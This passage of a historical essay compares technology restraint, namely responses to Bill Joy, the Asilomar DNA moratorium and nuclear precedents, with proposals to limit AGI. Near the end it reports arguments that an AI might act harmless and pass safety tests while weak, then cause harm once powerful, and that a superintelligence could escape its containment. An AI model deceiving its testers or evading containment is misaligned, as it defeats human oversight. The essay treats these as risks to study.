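More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. As More understood Joy, extinction is so terrible that people should accept a small sacrifice to make it much less likely. More thought Joy had misjudged both how far relinquishment would reduce the risk and how much people would have to give up. He put the chance of a successful worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, and he thought a partial one would raise the risk. On those estimates, relinquishment would be a bad bet even if people gave up nothing. He thought they would give up a great deal, because billions of people suffered from illnesses that new technology might cure. He counted ageing among these illnesses and called ordinary death the "serial extinction" of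 human beings.

Max More went further than most of Joy's critics would have, arguing that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival. He found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate" and valued the search for knowledge and the drive to exceed human limits. Joy held nearly the opposite view, that some knowledge was best forgone and that nobody should pursue near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction. More recognised that he and Joy disagreed about basic values as well as facts, and evidence about treaties could not have settled their disagreement about values.

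Kurzweil made a more ordinary appeal to benefits, such as human insulin and better AIDS treatments. He asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments would be cancelled because somebody might misuse the same methods. Joy had not proposed this, but his limits were so vague that a patient could not know which treatments would still be allowed.

Dyson also thought Joy had left out the benefits. Kevin Finneran's editorial *Weapons and Hope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises Dyson's argument that early in a major scientific development, nobody can predict how large the risks or benefits will be. Dyson concluded that people should go ahead and deal with dangers as they emerged. He cited John Milton in support. In 1644 Milton argued against members of Parliament who wanted to suppress unlicensed printing because they believed religious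 fanatics were using it to corrupt souls and overthrow the political order. Milton conceded that printing could do great mischief, but thought its benefits were too great to lose and that the authorities could deal with misuse later. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future Needs Us!* (2003), a notice of Dyson's essay, called the essay a "libertarian response".

Joy had already answered Dyson's argument, at least for the technologies that frightened him most. A government can prosecute a printer after a seditious book appears, and other writers can reply to the book, but Joy feared accidents that would leave nobody able to respond. If a replicating machine could destroy the biosphere in days, as he believed, dealing with the danger once it emerged would not work. Otherwise Dyson's advice was sensible, so their disagreement depended on a technical forecast that neither could check.

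### The controls that Joy left out

Joy had written that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". In *Don't Count Society Out*, Xerox's chief scientist John Seely Brown and his regular co-author Paul Duguid (2001) replied that society had brakes in its courts, regulators, protest movements, professional networks and markets. They objected to Joy's way of forecasting because extrapolating from the technology alone, which they called "tunnel vision", would miss these brakes.

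They took their first example from nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat people's homes and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would drive their cars. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had only about 100. Nuclear power ran into technical problems, public protest, regulation and the interests of gas and coal producers, none of which Langer had considered.

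They also cited a more recent case, genetically modified crops. In the late 1990s, supporters and opponents alike thought the industry was unstoppable. Soon afterwards, European groups raised legal and political obstacles, Indian protesters attacked seed companies, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, then spent hundreds of millions of dollars dealing with contaminated crops.

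This is good evidence that the public can stop a product it dislikes. Joy had also mentioned that people were uneasy about modified food and seemed to be rejecting the idea of selling it without labels. But consumers can only punish companies for products they know about. A boycott does not stop a military laboratory or a murderer with a home-made virus, and the StarLink affair began after the corn had got into other grain. Public pressure works best against a danger that emerges gradually and does limited harm at first.

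Brown and Duguid also argued that anything that copies itself needs a suitable environment, which people can often change. They cited an invasive seaweed spreading across the sea floor off France and California. It had no predators there, but it threatened other seaweeds, not human life. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs, and human hosts can organise against it. They argued that artificial replicators would be weaker still at first, and quoted Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who had worked at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, on how hard it would be to design a machine that could copy itself even under controlled conditions.

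Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerating a danger could do harm. Thomas Malthus had calculated that by 2000 the human population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger. Population instead grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. But his forecast had helped justify the harsh English Poor Laws of the 19th century. Brown and Duguid thought excessive fear of new technology might give governments a similar excuse to restrict civil liberties.

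Brown and Duguid's argument is weakest on AI. They thought computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the common sense, language and learning ability of a five-year-old child. They cited a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2000, where experts rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing humans at zero out of five. They also gave conversation as an example of what machines could not do, and machines now converse fluently. They could still be right that society will control AI, but they expected society to have much more time.

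Brown and Duguid also described Joy's solution, a little unfairly, as individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work. He had also asked for international verification and wanted learned societies to take up the problem. Kaysen's working group at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences later examined the question that divided them, whether existing legal, economic and social controls on new technology were "dangerously inadequate". Brown and Duguid called for "radically new institutions", as inventive as those created for the atomic age, rather than claiming that existing ones were enough. They hoped Joy's warning would prove false because people had acted on it.

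### Fine-grained relinquishment and the nanotechnology guidelines

Kurzweil accepted some relinquishment, but said that he and Joy disagreed about its "granularity", meaning how narrowly to define what people should give up. Kaczynski wanted to give up all modern technology. Kurzweil understood Joy to be giving up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil wanted engineers to give up particular designs, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment.

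Kurzweil's main example came from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare for nanotechnology. It had proposed an ethical guideline under which nanotechnologists would not develop physical entities that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Kurzweil also suggested banning self-replicating entities that contained their own instructions for replication. Under a design that Merkle called the "Broadcast Architecture", such machines would have to get their instructions from a secure central server, so a machine that escaped could not copy itself unless the server allowed it. Max More mentioned a related proposal of Drexler's, to build nanomachines that would quickly stop working unless somebody supplied an essential ingredient that was rare in nature.

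Kurzweil did not mention Asilomar in *Promise and Peril*. But Brown and Duguid wrote that the Foresight Institute had followed the example of NIH's recombinant DNA rules in creating its nanotechnology guidelines. Those rules grew out of the Asilomar meeting, so Asilomar indirectly influenced the guidelines.

The methods are similar too. Lewis (2009) describes how the biologists used bacteria that could survive only in the laboratory, and carried genes into them with pieces of DNA that could multiply only in certain hosts. Drexler's nanomachines and Merkle's server would also make the replicator depend on something it could not find outside. Kurzweil thought the Broadcast Architecture was impossible in biology because every cell carries its own DNA, so he expected nanotechnology to be safer in this respect.

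The biologists deferred experiments they could already do, whereas nobody could build the machines that the Foresight Institute wanted its colleagues to forgo. Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had written his master's thesis partly on self-replicating automata, made this point in a long reply to Joy, *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (Toth-Fejel, 2000). He wrote that nobody had managed to build a self-replicating machine in the half century since John von Neumann first described one. He thought that if engineers ever did, they could fairly easily design it to be unable to mutate. That is reassuring about runaway machines, but it also means that nobody had yet given up anything by keeping the guideline, so it had not faced the test that the moratorium of 1974 passed.

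Max More complained that Joy gave the Foresight Institute no credit for its years of planning. But Joy had mentioned the institute and its purpose, and had spoken at its first conference in 1989. He had also reread Drexler's book and found some of its proposed safeguards naive, though the only one he named was the shield. So he had considered this kind of restraint and thought it insufficient, but he did not explain why in any detail.

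Both Kurzweil and More admitted that guidelines would not stop everyone. In More's view, they could reduce accidents, but less cautious or less benevolent developers would ignore them. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technological "immune" responses to particular threats, and computer-assisted police surveillance. He noted that intelligence agencies already used software to pick out words in telephone conversations, and he expected hard conflicts between security and privacy. His objection that bans drive work underground applies to narrow bans as well as broad ones, and surveillance was part of his answer to that problem. Kurzweil's scheme would leave much more research alone than Joy's, but it would intrude on privacy in some of the same ways.

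Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could work. People had once feared that these viruses would destroy computer networks, but antivirus measures had kept the damage to less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit that computers brought. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anybody. He argued that this makes people more willing to release them and society more relaxed about stopping them, so society would respond far more intensely to something lethal. Society might plausibly try harder, but programmers improved their defences by learning from repeated attacks, and Joy worried that people might not survive the first serious attack by a biological virus or a nanomachine.

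### Dyson and the biologists

Joy's essay had quoted Dyson on how badly scientists restrain themselves, including his remark that the United States dropped the bomb because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no" and his description of the "technical arrogance" that overcame scientists at the sight of nuclear weapons. In his reply, Dyson offered Joy the recombinant DNA moratorium as an example. He did not take back what he had said about the physicists, but said that the biologists had behaved better.

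Phronesis started an online discussion of the essay with *Dyson On Grey Goo, Bioterrorism, and Censorship*, where one reader outlined Dyson's account of the history. By that outline, the moratorium lasted ten months, which fits the dates only if Dyson counted from the meeting of Berg's panel in April 1974. Afterwards the biologists divided experiments into classes, including one they considered too dangerous to allow.

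If some experiments remained forbidden, the biologists were practising fine-grained relinquishment, and the precedent supports Kurzweil's position more than it refutes Joy's. Joy had asked people to limit technologies that were too dangerous, and the biologists did much the same. Dyson saw a difference because, in his account, they had given up some applications without holding back scientific progress, whereas Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge itself. The distinction is somewhat less clear than Dyson made it, since a forbidden experiment might also have taught biologists something.

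Dyson held to this view in a later interview with the Peter Jennings Project (2009). The interviewer suggested that people cannot pick only the parts of science they like. Dyson answered that "you can up to a point", and said he was amazed at how well people had done with biology over the previous fifty years. He said biotechnology had "horrible dangers" but nobody could solve the problems of energy, disease and poverty without it.

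### What the AI-risk writers kept

None of these replies offered a narrow restraint that would work for AI. Both rules in *Promise and Peril* concern physical objects that copy themselves. Kurzweil asked there how anyone could count on superintelligent robots to remain friendly, but he proposed no guideline to ensure it. In *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that no purely technical safeguard would be reliable, because a greater intelligence would find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. An intelligent machine, unlike a weakened bacterium, might study its containment and look for a way out. Kurzweil put his hopes in open, competitive development, which he thought would give AI the values of the society that produced it.

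More had said in 2000 that runaway AI received less attention than nanotechnology and deserved more. He considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger by comparison. He wanted people to develop measures against "rogue AIs" and to merge with the new technology so that humans and machines would not become rivals. Writers who took up AI risk over the following years shared this concern, and most shared his doubts about relinquishment. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky called strategies unworkable if they needed everyone's cooperation. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider relinquishment viable either, and knew of no case in which people had permanently given up a general-purpose technology.

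Bostrom proposed differential technological progress, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. More and Kurzweil had also wanted to build defences quickly, but Bostrom gave more weight to delaying the dangerous technologies. Drexler had been arguing for defences since 1986, so all three may have taken the idea of building them from him. Posner's proposed federal board, which could forbid particular research, resembled fine-grained relinquishment. Goertzel and Pitt were closest to More and Kurzweil in preferring open development to regulation.

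Brown and Duguid's faith in social controls appealed less to anyone who expected an intelligence explosion. Protesters and regulators took years to change the course of nuclear power, and a hard takeoff might allow them much less time. Yudkowsky agreed with Kurzweil that people could not rely on controlling a machine much more intelligent than themselves, but he did not expect open competition to make it friendly. He wanted researchers to work out how to give an AI safe goals before anyone built one.

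## A hazard that people could see

In 1971 Robert Pollack could tell Paul Berg which experiment worried him and how it might hurt people. Anyone who wanted to stop AGI forty years later could not be as specific, because nobody knew which experiment would produce it or what the first harm would look like. Several AI-risk writers thought this would make a ban very hard to get.

### The experiment that Pollack objected to

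Berg's laboratory planned to use DNA from lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, to carry SV40 genes into *E. coli*. The bacteria would copy the hybrid DNA as they multiplied, giving Berg enough for later experiments. Pollack and other colleagues were alarmed because SV40 causes tumours in mice and can turn human cells cancerous, as Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* explains.

A disaster would have needed several things to go wrong in turn. Some of the bacteria would have to escape the laboratory, perhaps inside somebody who worked there. They would have to survive in that person's gut or pass their new genes to the bacteria already living there. The SV40 genes would then have to get into human cells and make them cancerous. If the altered bacteria also spread from person to person, the result might be what Berg called "an epidemic of cancer" in an interview with Grace.

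Nobody knew how likely any of these steps was, but biologists knew how to investigate them. At Asilomar in 1975 they listed the gaps in their knowledge. They knew little about how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder their survival. They knew nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal genes could infect an animal. They gave this research high priority in the National Academy of Sciences statement and admitted that molecular biologists would need help from specialists in bacterial infection.

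The 1974 moratorium was specific too. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg's panel asked colleagues to defer work on antibiotic resistance but exempted combinations of resistance that already existed in nature. It urged caution with ordinary animal DNA because this often contains sequences resembling those of tumour viruses. Researchers could usually tell from the letter whether it covered an experiment they were planning.

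### Matching the barriers to the risk

The Asilomar participants replaced the moratorium with a scale of four risk levels, each with its own laboratory precautions. For the riskier work, they also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria and weakened vectors, the pieces of DNA that carry new genes into a host.

| Level | Kind of experiment | Laboratory precautions | Bacteria and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
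| Minimal risk | Researchers can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating, drinking or smoking | No special requirement |
| Low risk | The organism is new, but seems unlikely to be much more harmful or to resist treatment | The same, plus no pipetting by mouth, entry for staff only, and safety cabinets for work that releases fine droplets | Existing kinds, until safer ones become available |
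| Moderate risk | The organism might have a significant ability to cause disease or disrupt its surroundings | The same, plus gloves, filters on vacuum lines, and lower air pressure inside than outside | Kinds that multiply much less well outside the laboratory |
| High risk | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, protective clothing, showers on leaving, and treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested kinds that cannot grow outside the laboratory |

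The scientists at Asilomar sorted experiments mainly by where the DNA came from. If two kinds of bacteria already exchanged genes in nature, researchers could usually combine their DNA at the lowest level of containment. DNA from birds and mammals, especially primates, called for moderate-risk containment and weakened bacteria, because it might contain hidden viruses that could harm people. DNA from cold-blooded animals needed only low-risk containment, with the safest bacteria then available, unless the animal made something dangerous such as a toxin. The frog genes that Cohen, Boyer and Morrow had copied in 1973 would therefore have raised less concern than genes from a monkey.

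Berg's original experiment fell under the heading of animal viruses. A researcher who wanted to put all of SV40's DNA into *E. coli* would need a moderate-risk laboratory and bacteria shown to grow poorly outside it. The participants expected such bacteria to be available soon, so in practice they were telling Berg to wait. They allowed existing vectors only for purified pieces of viral DNA from harmless regions or from viruses that did not cause cancer.

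Some experiments were off limits at every level of containment. The participants asked researchers not to copy DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes, and not to grow more than ten litres of any culture that could make a product harmful to people, animals or plants.

This sorting relied heavily on guesswork. The participants wrote that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and they expected to move experiments up or down the scale as they learned more. The NIH committee then spent a year and a half on the official guidelines, according to Singer, who had co-chaired the 1973 Gordon Conference.

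The participants relied more on weakened bacteria than on air locks, and thought they could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. This was too optimistic. Grace reports that the special strains of *E. coli* were less crippled than their designers believed. She also points out that the value of containment depends on what is being contained. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures halve the number of stomach aches, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

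Grace was discussing germs, but her example applies even more to AGI as Yudkowsky and Bostrom imagined it. If the first accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the scale of containment.

### How the estimates came down

Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, studied part of the chain of events that Pollack had feared. They gave animals bare DNA from polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents, without the protein coat that helps the virus enter cells. The DNA was roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the intact virus at starting an infection when injected into mice, though a thousandth of a microgram or less could still infect a mouse. Animals that ate microgram quantities of the DNA did not become infected.

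In a second study that March, Israel's group put the complete viral DNA into plasmids, then put the plasmids into live *E. coli*. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. None of the mice developed a polyoma infection, even though the bacteria carried everything needed to make the virus.

This was about as direct a test of Pollack's worry as anyone could run without using people, though it was limited by using mice, and polyoma instead of SV40. The result also provided little evidence about toxin genes, because a toxin can do its damage from inside the gut, whereas viral DNA has to get out of the bacterium and into the animal's cells. But it showed that one of the most alarming steps was much harder than it had looked in 1971.

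Biologists had other reasons to worry less. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that researchers already knew before Asilomar that mutant microbes tended to be weak. They learned later that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time, so recombinant organisms were less novel than they had seemed. As the evidence accumulated, NIH relaxed its rules.

In Nautilus, Gallagher gives two explanations for why no disaster happened, without quite choosing between them. The first is that the pessimists were wrong, including the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who had warned of the "awesome irreversibility" of the research, and Liebe Cavalieri, who wanted the Nobel committee to announce that it would never give a prize for it. The second is that biologists prevented a disaster by being extremely careful. The mouse experiments support the first explanation, at least for tumour viruses in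 *E. coli*, because the bacteria did not infect animals even when researchers fed the bacteria to them.

That does not make the moratorium a mistake. Grace notes that a scientist could reasonably think a disaster unlikely and still want to prepare for it. She found present-day scientists divided on whether their predecessors should have known better. In arguments about AGI, the episode is evidence that scientists will stop work over an unproven danger, but it also gives sceptics a well-known example of a danger that probably never existed.

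### Hiroshima and the atmosphere

Nuclear weapons left less room for doubt, because after August 1945 nobody needed a theory to believe that one bomb could destroy a city. Grace lists the memory of scientists' part in making the bomb among the influences that made some biologists cautious in the 1970s.

But proof of the danger did not bring restraint quickly. The Baruch Plan failed soon after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not come into force until 25 years after the bombing. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) observed that states kept developing nuclear weapons for years despite the obvious threat. When a government sees a weapon destroy a city, it learns that the weapon is both dangerous and useful to own.

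The physicists of the Manhattan Project had also faced a danger that they could not test safely, even on a small scale, so they had to rely on calculation. They wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make more nuclei fuse, until the fire had spread around the world. Their informal calculations during the war indicated that such a disaster was extremely improbable. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller reached the same conclusion through a more formal analysis. As Shulman and Armstrong remarked, a report written after the tests could not have protected anyone if the wartime answer had been wrong.

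The episode seems relevant to AGI because it involved possible human extinction, a military project and a race against an enemy. Joy had used it as evidence that momentum carried the physicists along. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong drew a more cautious lesson. The calculations had been reassuring, so no general or president ever had to choose between a decisive weapon and a substantial risk of killing everyone. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether leaders would give up or delay a military advantage to avoid a larger risk of global catastrophe.

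They were right about large risks, though the episode may be informative about small ones. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Joy's figure of three in a million implies about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. If the figure is accurate, the people in charge accepted that risk without asking anybody outside the project. This is some evidence of how a secret project treats an unlikely danger to the whole world, but it does not show what the same people would have done if the figure had been one in ten.

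### Why AGI seemed to offer no equivalent

Shulman and Armstrong thought states had better reasons to control AI than to control nuclear weapons. One more nuclear power is tolerable in a world that already has several, because deterrence still works. A single project capable of starting an intelligence explosion might endanger every country at once, either by accident or by giving its owner overwhelming military power. But these reasons were theoretical, and the benefits of AI were already visible. Each small advance was expected to bring economic and humanitarian gains far larger than its immediate drawbacks, while the feared event was distant, unfamiliar and hard to predict. They concluded that governments would seem to need "strong evidence of very high near-term risks" to ban AI outright.

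The danger Shulman and Armstrong described would also be hard to demonstrate in advance. Following Omohundro, they argued that many kinds of AI could benefit from appearing harmless while they were weak. Such a system might pass its safety tests and then cause great harm once it had improved itself and gained more power. On their account, a negative result from an advanced AI might mean that the system is safe, or that it has a reason to look safe. A negative result from testing polyoma DNA in mice is informative because the DNA does not behave differently when a scientist is watching.

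A slow start could also keep people from seeing the hazard. Sotala and Yampolskiy imagined ten years of gradual progress after the first AGI, during which people would come to feel secure, followed by a hardware breakthrough that suddenly made the machines far more powerful.

Goertzel and Pitt raised a different problem, that nobody could say what a ban should cover. They did not believe governments would give up the narrow AI of the time, and gave deliberately absurd examples. They could not imagine officials setting an IQ limit for video game characters, or the US government ordering search engines back to the standard of AltaVista in 1997 because modern ones used language processing that might lead to AGI. If a government banned AI trading systems, somebody would have to stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing an approved statistical formula with a better machine learning method.

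Forbidding AGI while allowing narrow AI would require a way to tell them apart. Goertzel and Pitt thought there was a real difference, but knew of no test that could separate a competent narrow system from one well on the way to AGI. About a dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop largely to devise such tests, but they reached no definite conclusions and recommended a looser judgement based on several different evaluations. An earlier workshop, funded by the US Navy's research office, had achieved even less. Goertzel and Pitt's own software, OpenCog, was an example of the difficulty, since they were building it as a step towards AGI but its learning components also worked as narrow AI.

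Some early AI-risk writers asked at what level of intelligence a government would ban a conversational search tool, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. Conversational search tools have since become ordinary products, so the question is no longer hypothetical.

Goertzel and Pitt had a stake in the answer, since they would have been among the first people affected by a ban. But their difficulty was real, and Sotala and Yampolskiy, who had no AGI project to protect, also saw no clear way to define dangerous AGI.

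### Waiting for an "AGI Sputnik"

Goertzel and Pitt then asked whether the problem would solve itself once AGI was closer. They used "AGI Sputnik" for the moment when people would come to see human-level AGI as realistic in the short to medium term. Before that moment, they thought, nobody would accept a ban, because AGI would sound like science fiction and narrow AI would be making people richer. Afterwards, they thought, it would be too late, because some countries might want to stop but others would see the benefits and speed up development, and diplomats would negotiate slowly while the technology changed rapidly.

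They allowed for one exception. If the Sputnik turned out to be largely an illusion, with severe technical obstacles between it and full AGI, governments would have a frightened public and some time, and might be able to set up treaties like those on nuclear weapons. Oddly, their argument implies that a ban becomes feasible if people are wrongly convinced that AGI is near.

In Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary of the argument, regulation might need an AGI Sputnik. Goertzel and Pitt were more pessimistic and thought an explicit ban very unlikely both before and after one.

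The name they chose suggests a weakness in the idea. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the Americans responded by spending far more on rockets and science. Unlike Hiroshima, Sputnik proved that something was possible without also proving that it was terrible. An impressive AI that everybody admired would do the same, and might well attract money and talent to the field. It would not supply the evidence of danger that Shulman and Armstrong were asking for.

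### Whether the hazard had to be visible

All these arguments assume that people restrain a technology when they can see what it does. The bomb fits this assumption only loosely, because the treaty took so long, and recombinant DNA does not fit it at all. Nobody had fallen ill when Berg's panel called for the moratorium in 1974, so governments and scientists do not always need a demonstration before they act.

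A lack of vivid images does not explain the absence of a ban on AGI either. Grace reports a common claim that *The Andromeda Strain*, the 1971 film of Michael Crichton's story about a deadly microbe, had stirred up public fear of recombinant DNA. But many more films had depicted the dangers of AGI. Goertzel and Pitt complained of "one science fiction film after another" about them, and none had brought a ban any closer.

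The biologists' advantage was that their fear was specific. Grace looked at whether people act only on concrete risks, and found that the answer depended on what "concrete" meant. The risks of recombinant DNA were speculative, apparently very unlikely and hard to estimate, but they involved particular scenarios that might follow very soon if somebody took known steps with existing equipment. Berg's laboratory had already made at least one potentially dangerous molecule. Grace left open whether this counts against the idea that people ignore abstract dangers, but the case suggests that people can act without proof if they have a clear enough account of what might go wrong.

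Timing also mattered. David Baltimore told Grace that the conference had spent little time on dangers more than five years away, because the participants were busy with what was already possible. They also excluded genetic engineering of human beings and biological weapons from the agenda. Berg explained that they felt they had no control over germ warfare and did not want to take on all of medical ethics at the same time. So the people who stopped work over a tumour virus in a gut bacterium set aside larger and vaguer questions about what their science might lead to, and AGI in 2012 resembled those questions.

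Goertzel and Pitt's point about definitions matters more than the lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. The biologists at Asilomar could restrain themselves without giving up most of their research because they could name the experiments that worried them. Nobody could make a similar list of AGI experiments without knowing how to build AGI.

Even so, Goertzel and Pitt may have asked for too much precision. The biologists had no rigorous test for a dangerous organism, so they used rough substitutes, such as whether an animal was warm-blooded or whether a culture exceeded ten litres. Nobody thought a flask became dangerous at exactly that volume. A rule for AI might likewise have used something measurable that tended to go with danger, such as the amount of computing power, without settling what AGI was. The biologists knew roughly how each substitute was connected with harm, since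 a bigger culture means more bacteria to spill. The AI-risk writers had weaker grounds for choosing one, but a crude rule that officials can revise does not need a perfect definition.

A visible accident would not necessarily produce the right rule either. Sotala and Yampolskiy mentioned the "flash crash" of 2010, when rapid automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in the stock market. By the time they wrote, people were calling for regulation of high-speed trading, but Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that rules about such applications would extend to basic research on AGI. People who have seen a trading program go wrong will want controls on trading programs. Controlling a general machine that does not yet exist takes a further argument, which sceptics can reject without disputing anything about the accident.

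Grant Wilson, a lawyer, made the most detailed regulatory proposal that Sotala and Yampolskiy found, and it did not require an accident to happen first. He recommended an international treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or another dangerous line of research. If they agreed that there was, states would have to regulate the research and might have to prohibit it temporarily. This resembles what happened in 1974, when informed concern was enough to stop work before anyone had proof. But the treaty would also have given the decision to experts, and most members of a panel of AI researchers that considered the long-term dangers in 2009 were sceptical of them.

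## A small group of experts able to bind themselves

Wilson's treaty would have depended on experts being willing to stop work in their own field. Biologists did so in 1974. In 1939, Leo Szilard had asked nuclear physicists only to keep their results out of print, and a group in Paris refused. When leading AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2009 to consider the long-term dangers of their subject, most saw no urgent reason to act.

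### Who could do the experiments, and who was invited

The number of people who could splice genes in 1974 is hard to estimate because it was rising so quickly. Berg told Grace that his laboratory's first method required so many enzymes, and so much skill, that he expected few others to try it. A year later the new enzyme had made the job easy, and suppliers sold everything a beginner would need. Baltimore knew of nobody who had predicted this. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, thought the spread of the technique was itself a reason for the alarm, since leading scientists began to worry once less skilled people could do what previously only they could.

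So the biologists soon lost their monopoly on the technique, but their field was small and had a clear set of leaders. Krimsky wrote that the signatories of the 1974 letter read like "a Who's Who in molecular biology", and the astronomer Martin Rees later suggested that the field's small size had made a voluntary consensus easier to reach. Even so, Baltimore knew of no precedent for a moratorium and was unsure that the panel could achieve one. The panel asked for less than it might have. Baltimore said that the case for deferring work on ordinary animal DNA was more convoluted than the case against the other experiments, and that pressing it hard would have made the whole letter harder to accept.

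Berg and Baltimore organised the Asilomar conference with Maxine Singer, Sydney Brenner and Richard Roblin. They drew most of the participants from fields that stood to gain from the research. More than fifty participants came from outside the United States. Richard Novick, who led the working group on plasmids, wanted scientists who knew the basic work and worried about where it might lead. Few health specialists came, and nobody represented environmental groups. Eli Lilly, the main producer of insulin, sent someone. About fifteen journalists took part in the discussions on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

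The organisers expected to lose a vote, so they planned to present the recommendations as their own without holding one. On the last day Brenner asked for a show of hands anyway. According to one observer, no more than five or six people opposed any part of the statement.

James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, some of the most eminent people in the room, were among the few who voted against the statement. Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind. Cohen and Boyer, whose experiments had set off the alarm, both disliked the conference intensely. Boyer called it "a nightmare", and Cohen said that people with contrary views had been afraid to express them. If Cohen was right, the show of hands exaggerated how much the participants agreed. The plasmid group was also angry, because it thought the organisers had ignored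 much of its work and put the strictest limits on people who handled bacteria. Novick wanted the group's report published in full, but the organisers refused in case it looked like a minority report.

### Why the biologists complied

The moratorium carried no penalties, yet Berg and Singer later wrote that everybody had observed it, and Grace accepts this. Berg and Singer had helped bring it about, so they are not neutral witnesses. Watson's complaints are in a way better evidence, because he thought the fears were baseless but waited anyway. He remembered spending a couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science.

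Watson's case also bears on Sotala and Yampolskiy's warning that rules might fail if developers privately thought the fears overblown. Many of the biologists did think so. Berg told Grace that the members of his own panel believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", although none could say that the risk was zero. Lewis writes that most of the scientists involved felt the same about most of the experiments, but that few wanted to chance being catastrophically wrong. Something other than a belief that the experiments were dangerous must therefore have led them to comply.

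Pressure from colleagues was part of what restrained the scientists. When Pollack first objected to Berg's experiment, Berg was annoyed and argued back. He then consulted other scientists, found that most of them were against it too, and gave it up. But the same pressure could push people towards taking risks. Before the moratorium, the virologist Andrew Lewis hesitated to share a hybrid of SV40 and a human respiratory virus with other laboratories. Watson threatened to complain to the director of NIH, to *Science* and to Congress unless Lewis released it. Lewis's caution went against the custom that scientists share materials with one another.

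Fear of the law also mattered. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, had asked Berg for a chance to speak. On the last evening he explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if recombinant organisms hurt somebody. He also told them that the Department of Labor was responsible for safety in their laboratories, and some of them imagined surprise inspections and fines. Berg remembered that several scientists "blanched", and he thought the session changed the outcome of the meeting. People who had been inclined to carry on as before now wanted to recommend something. Brenner had been warning throughout that if they did nothing, the public would condemn them and legislation would follow. The scientists much preferred rules from NIH, which already funded their work, to rules from outsiders.

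Funding also gave scientists a reason to follow the guidelines. Baltimore told Grace that NIH provided more than 90 per cent of research funds in the field. Two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to insist on the NIH rules too. Universities had to sign an agreement to follow the guidelines and could lose their grants if they broke it. The risk of losing funding explains well why academic scientists kept to the guidelines after 1976, but it does less to explain the earlier moratorium, which no funder enforced.

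The biologists also gave up fairly little in the moratorium. It lasted about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment, and everybody expected a decision at the end. Grace points out that stopping the whole field would have been a far greater sacrifice, so the biologists' success at something smaller is weak evidence about whether they could have done it. She also doubts that a moderate risk with no firm evidence would have led them to try, given how much they wanted to continue and how many of them believed that nobody should constrain science.

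### Industry and the military

Companies did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, and many people expected them to take advantage of this. Berg told Grace that companies followed the guidelines more carefully than almost any university. They did so because their plants stood in the middle of towns, where neighbours could picket them, and because they had more money than universities for secure buildings. Berg also mentioned that for the first five or ten years most corporate laboratories employed nobody who understood the technique, which seems at least as important. Academic scientists could make rules for industry partly because industry was so far behind them.

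Berg came to believe that the prospect of profit had ended talk in Congress of banning recombinant DNA research, citing the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech and its first sale of shares. The share sale cannot have stopped the main bills, which had stalled before it took place in 1980, but the company's founding in 1976 might have helped stop them. In 2008 Berg advised publicly funded scientists to agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominated a field it would "simply be too late". Rees thought that competition and commercial pressure had already made another voluntary consensus much harder to reach.

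The agreement did not cover military programmes. The organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda, but the plasmid group thought that military use might be the greatest hazard and called for a treaty to forbid it. After the conference, Baltimore wrote to Fred Iklé at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to ask whether the Biological Weapons Convention already covered such work. After the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer weapons. Berg and Singer's statement that everybody observed the moratorium applies only to scientists who cared about their opinion.

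### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

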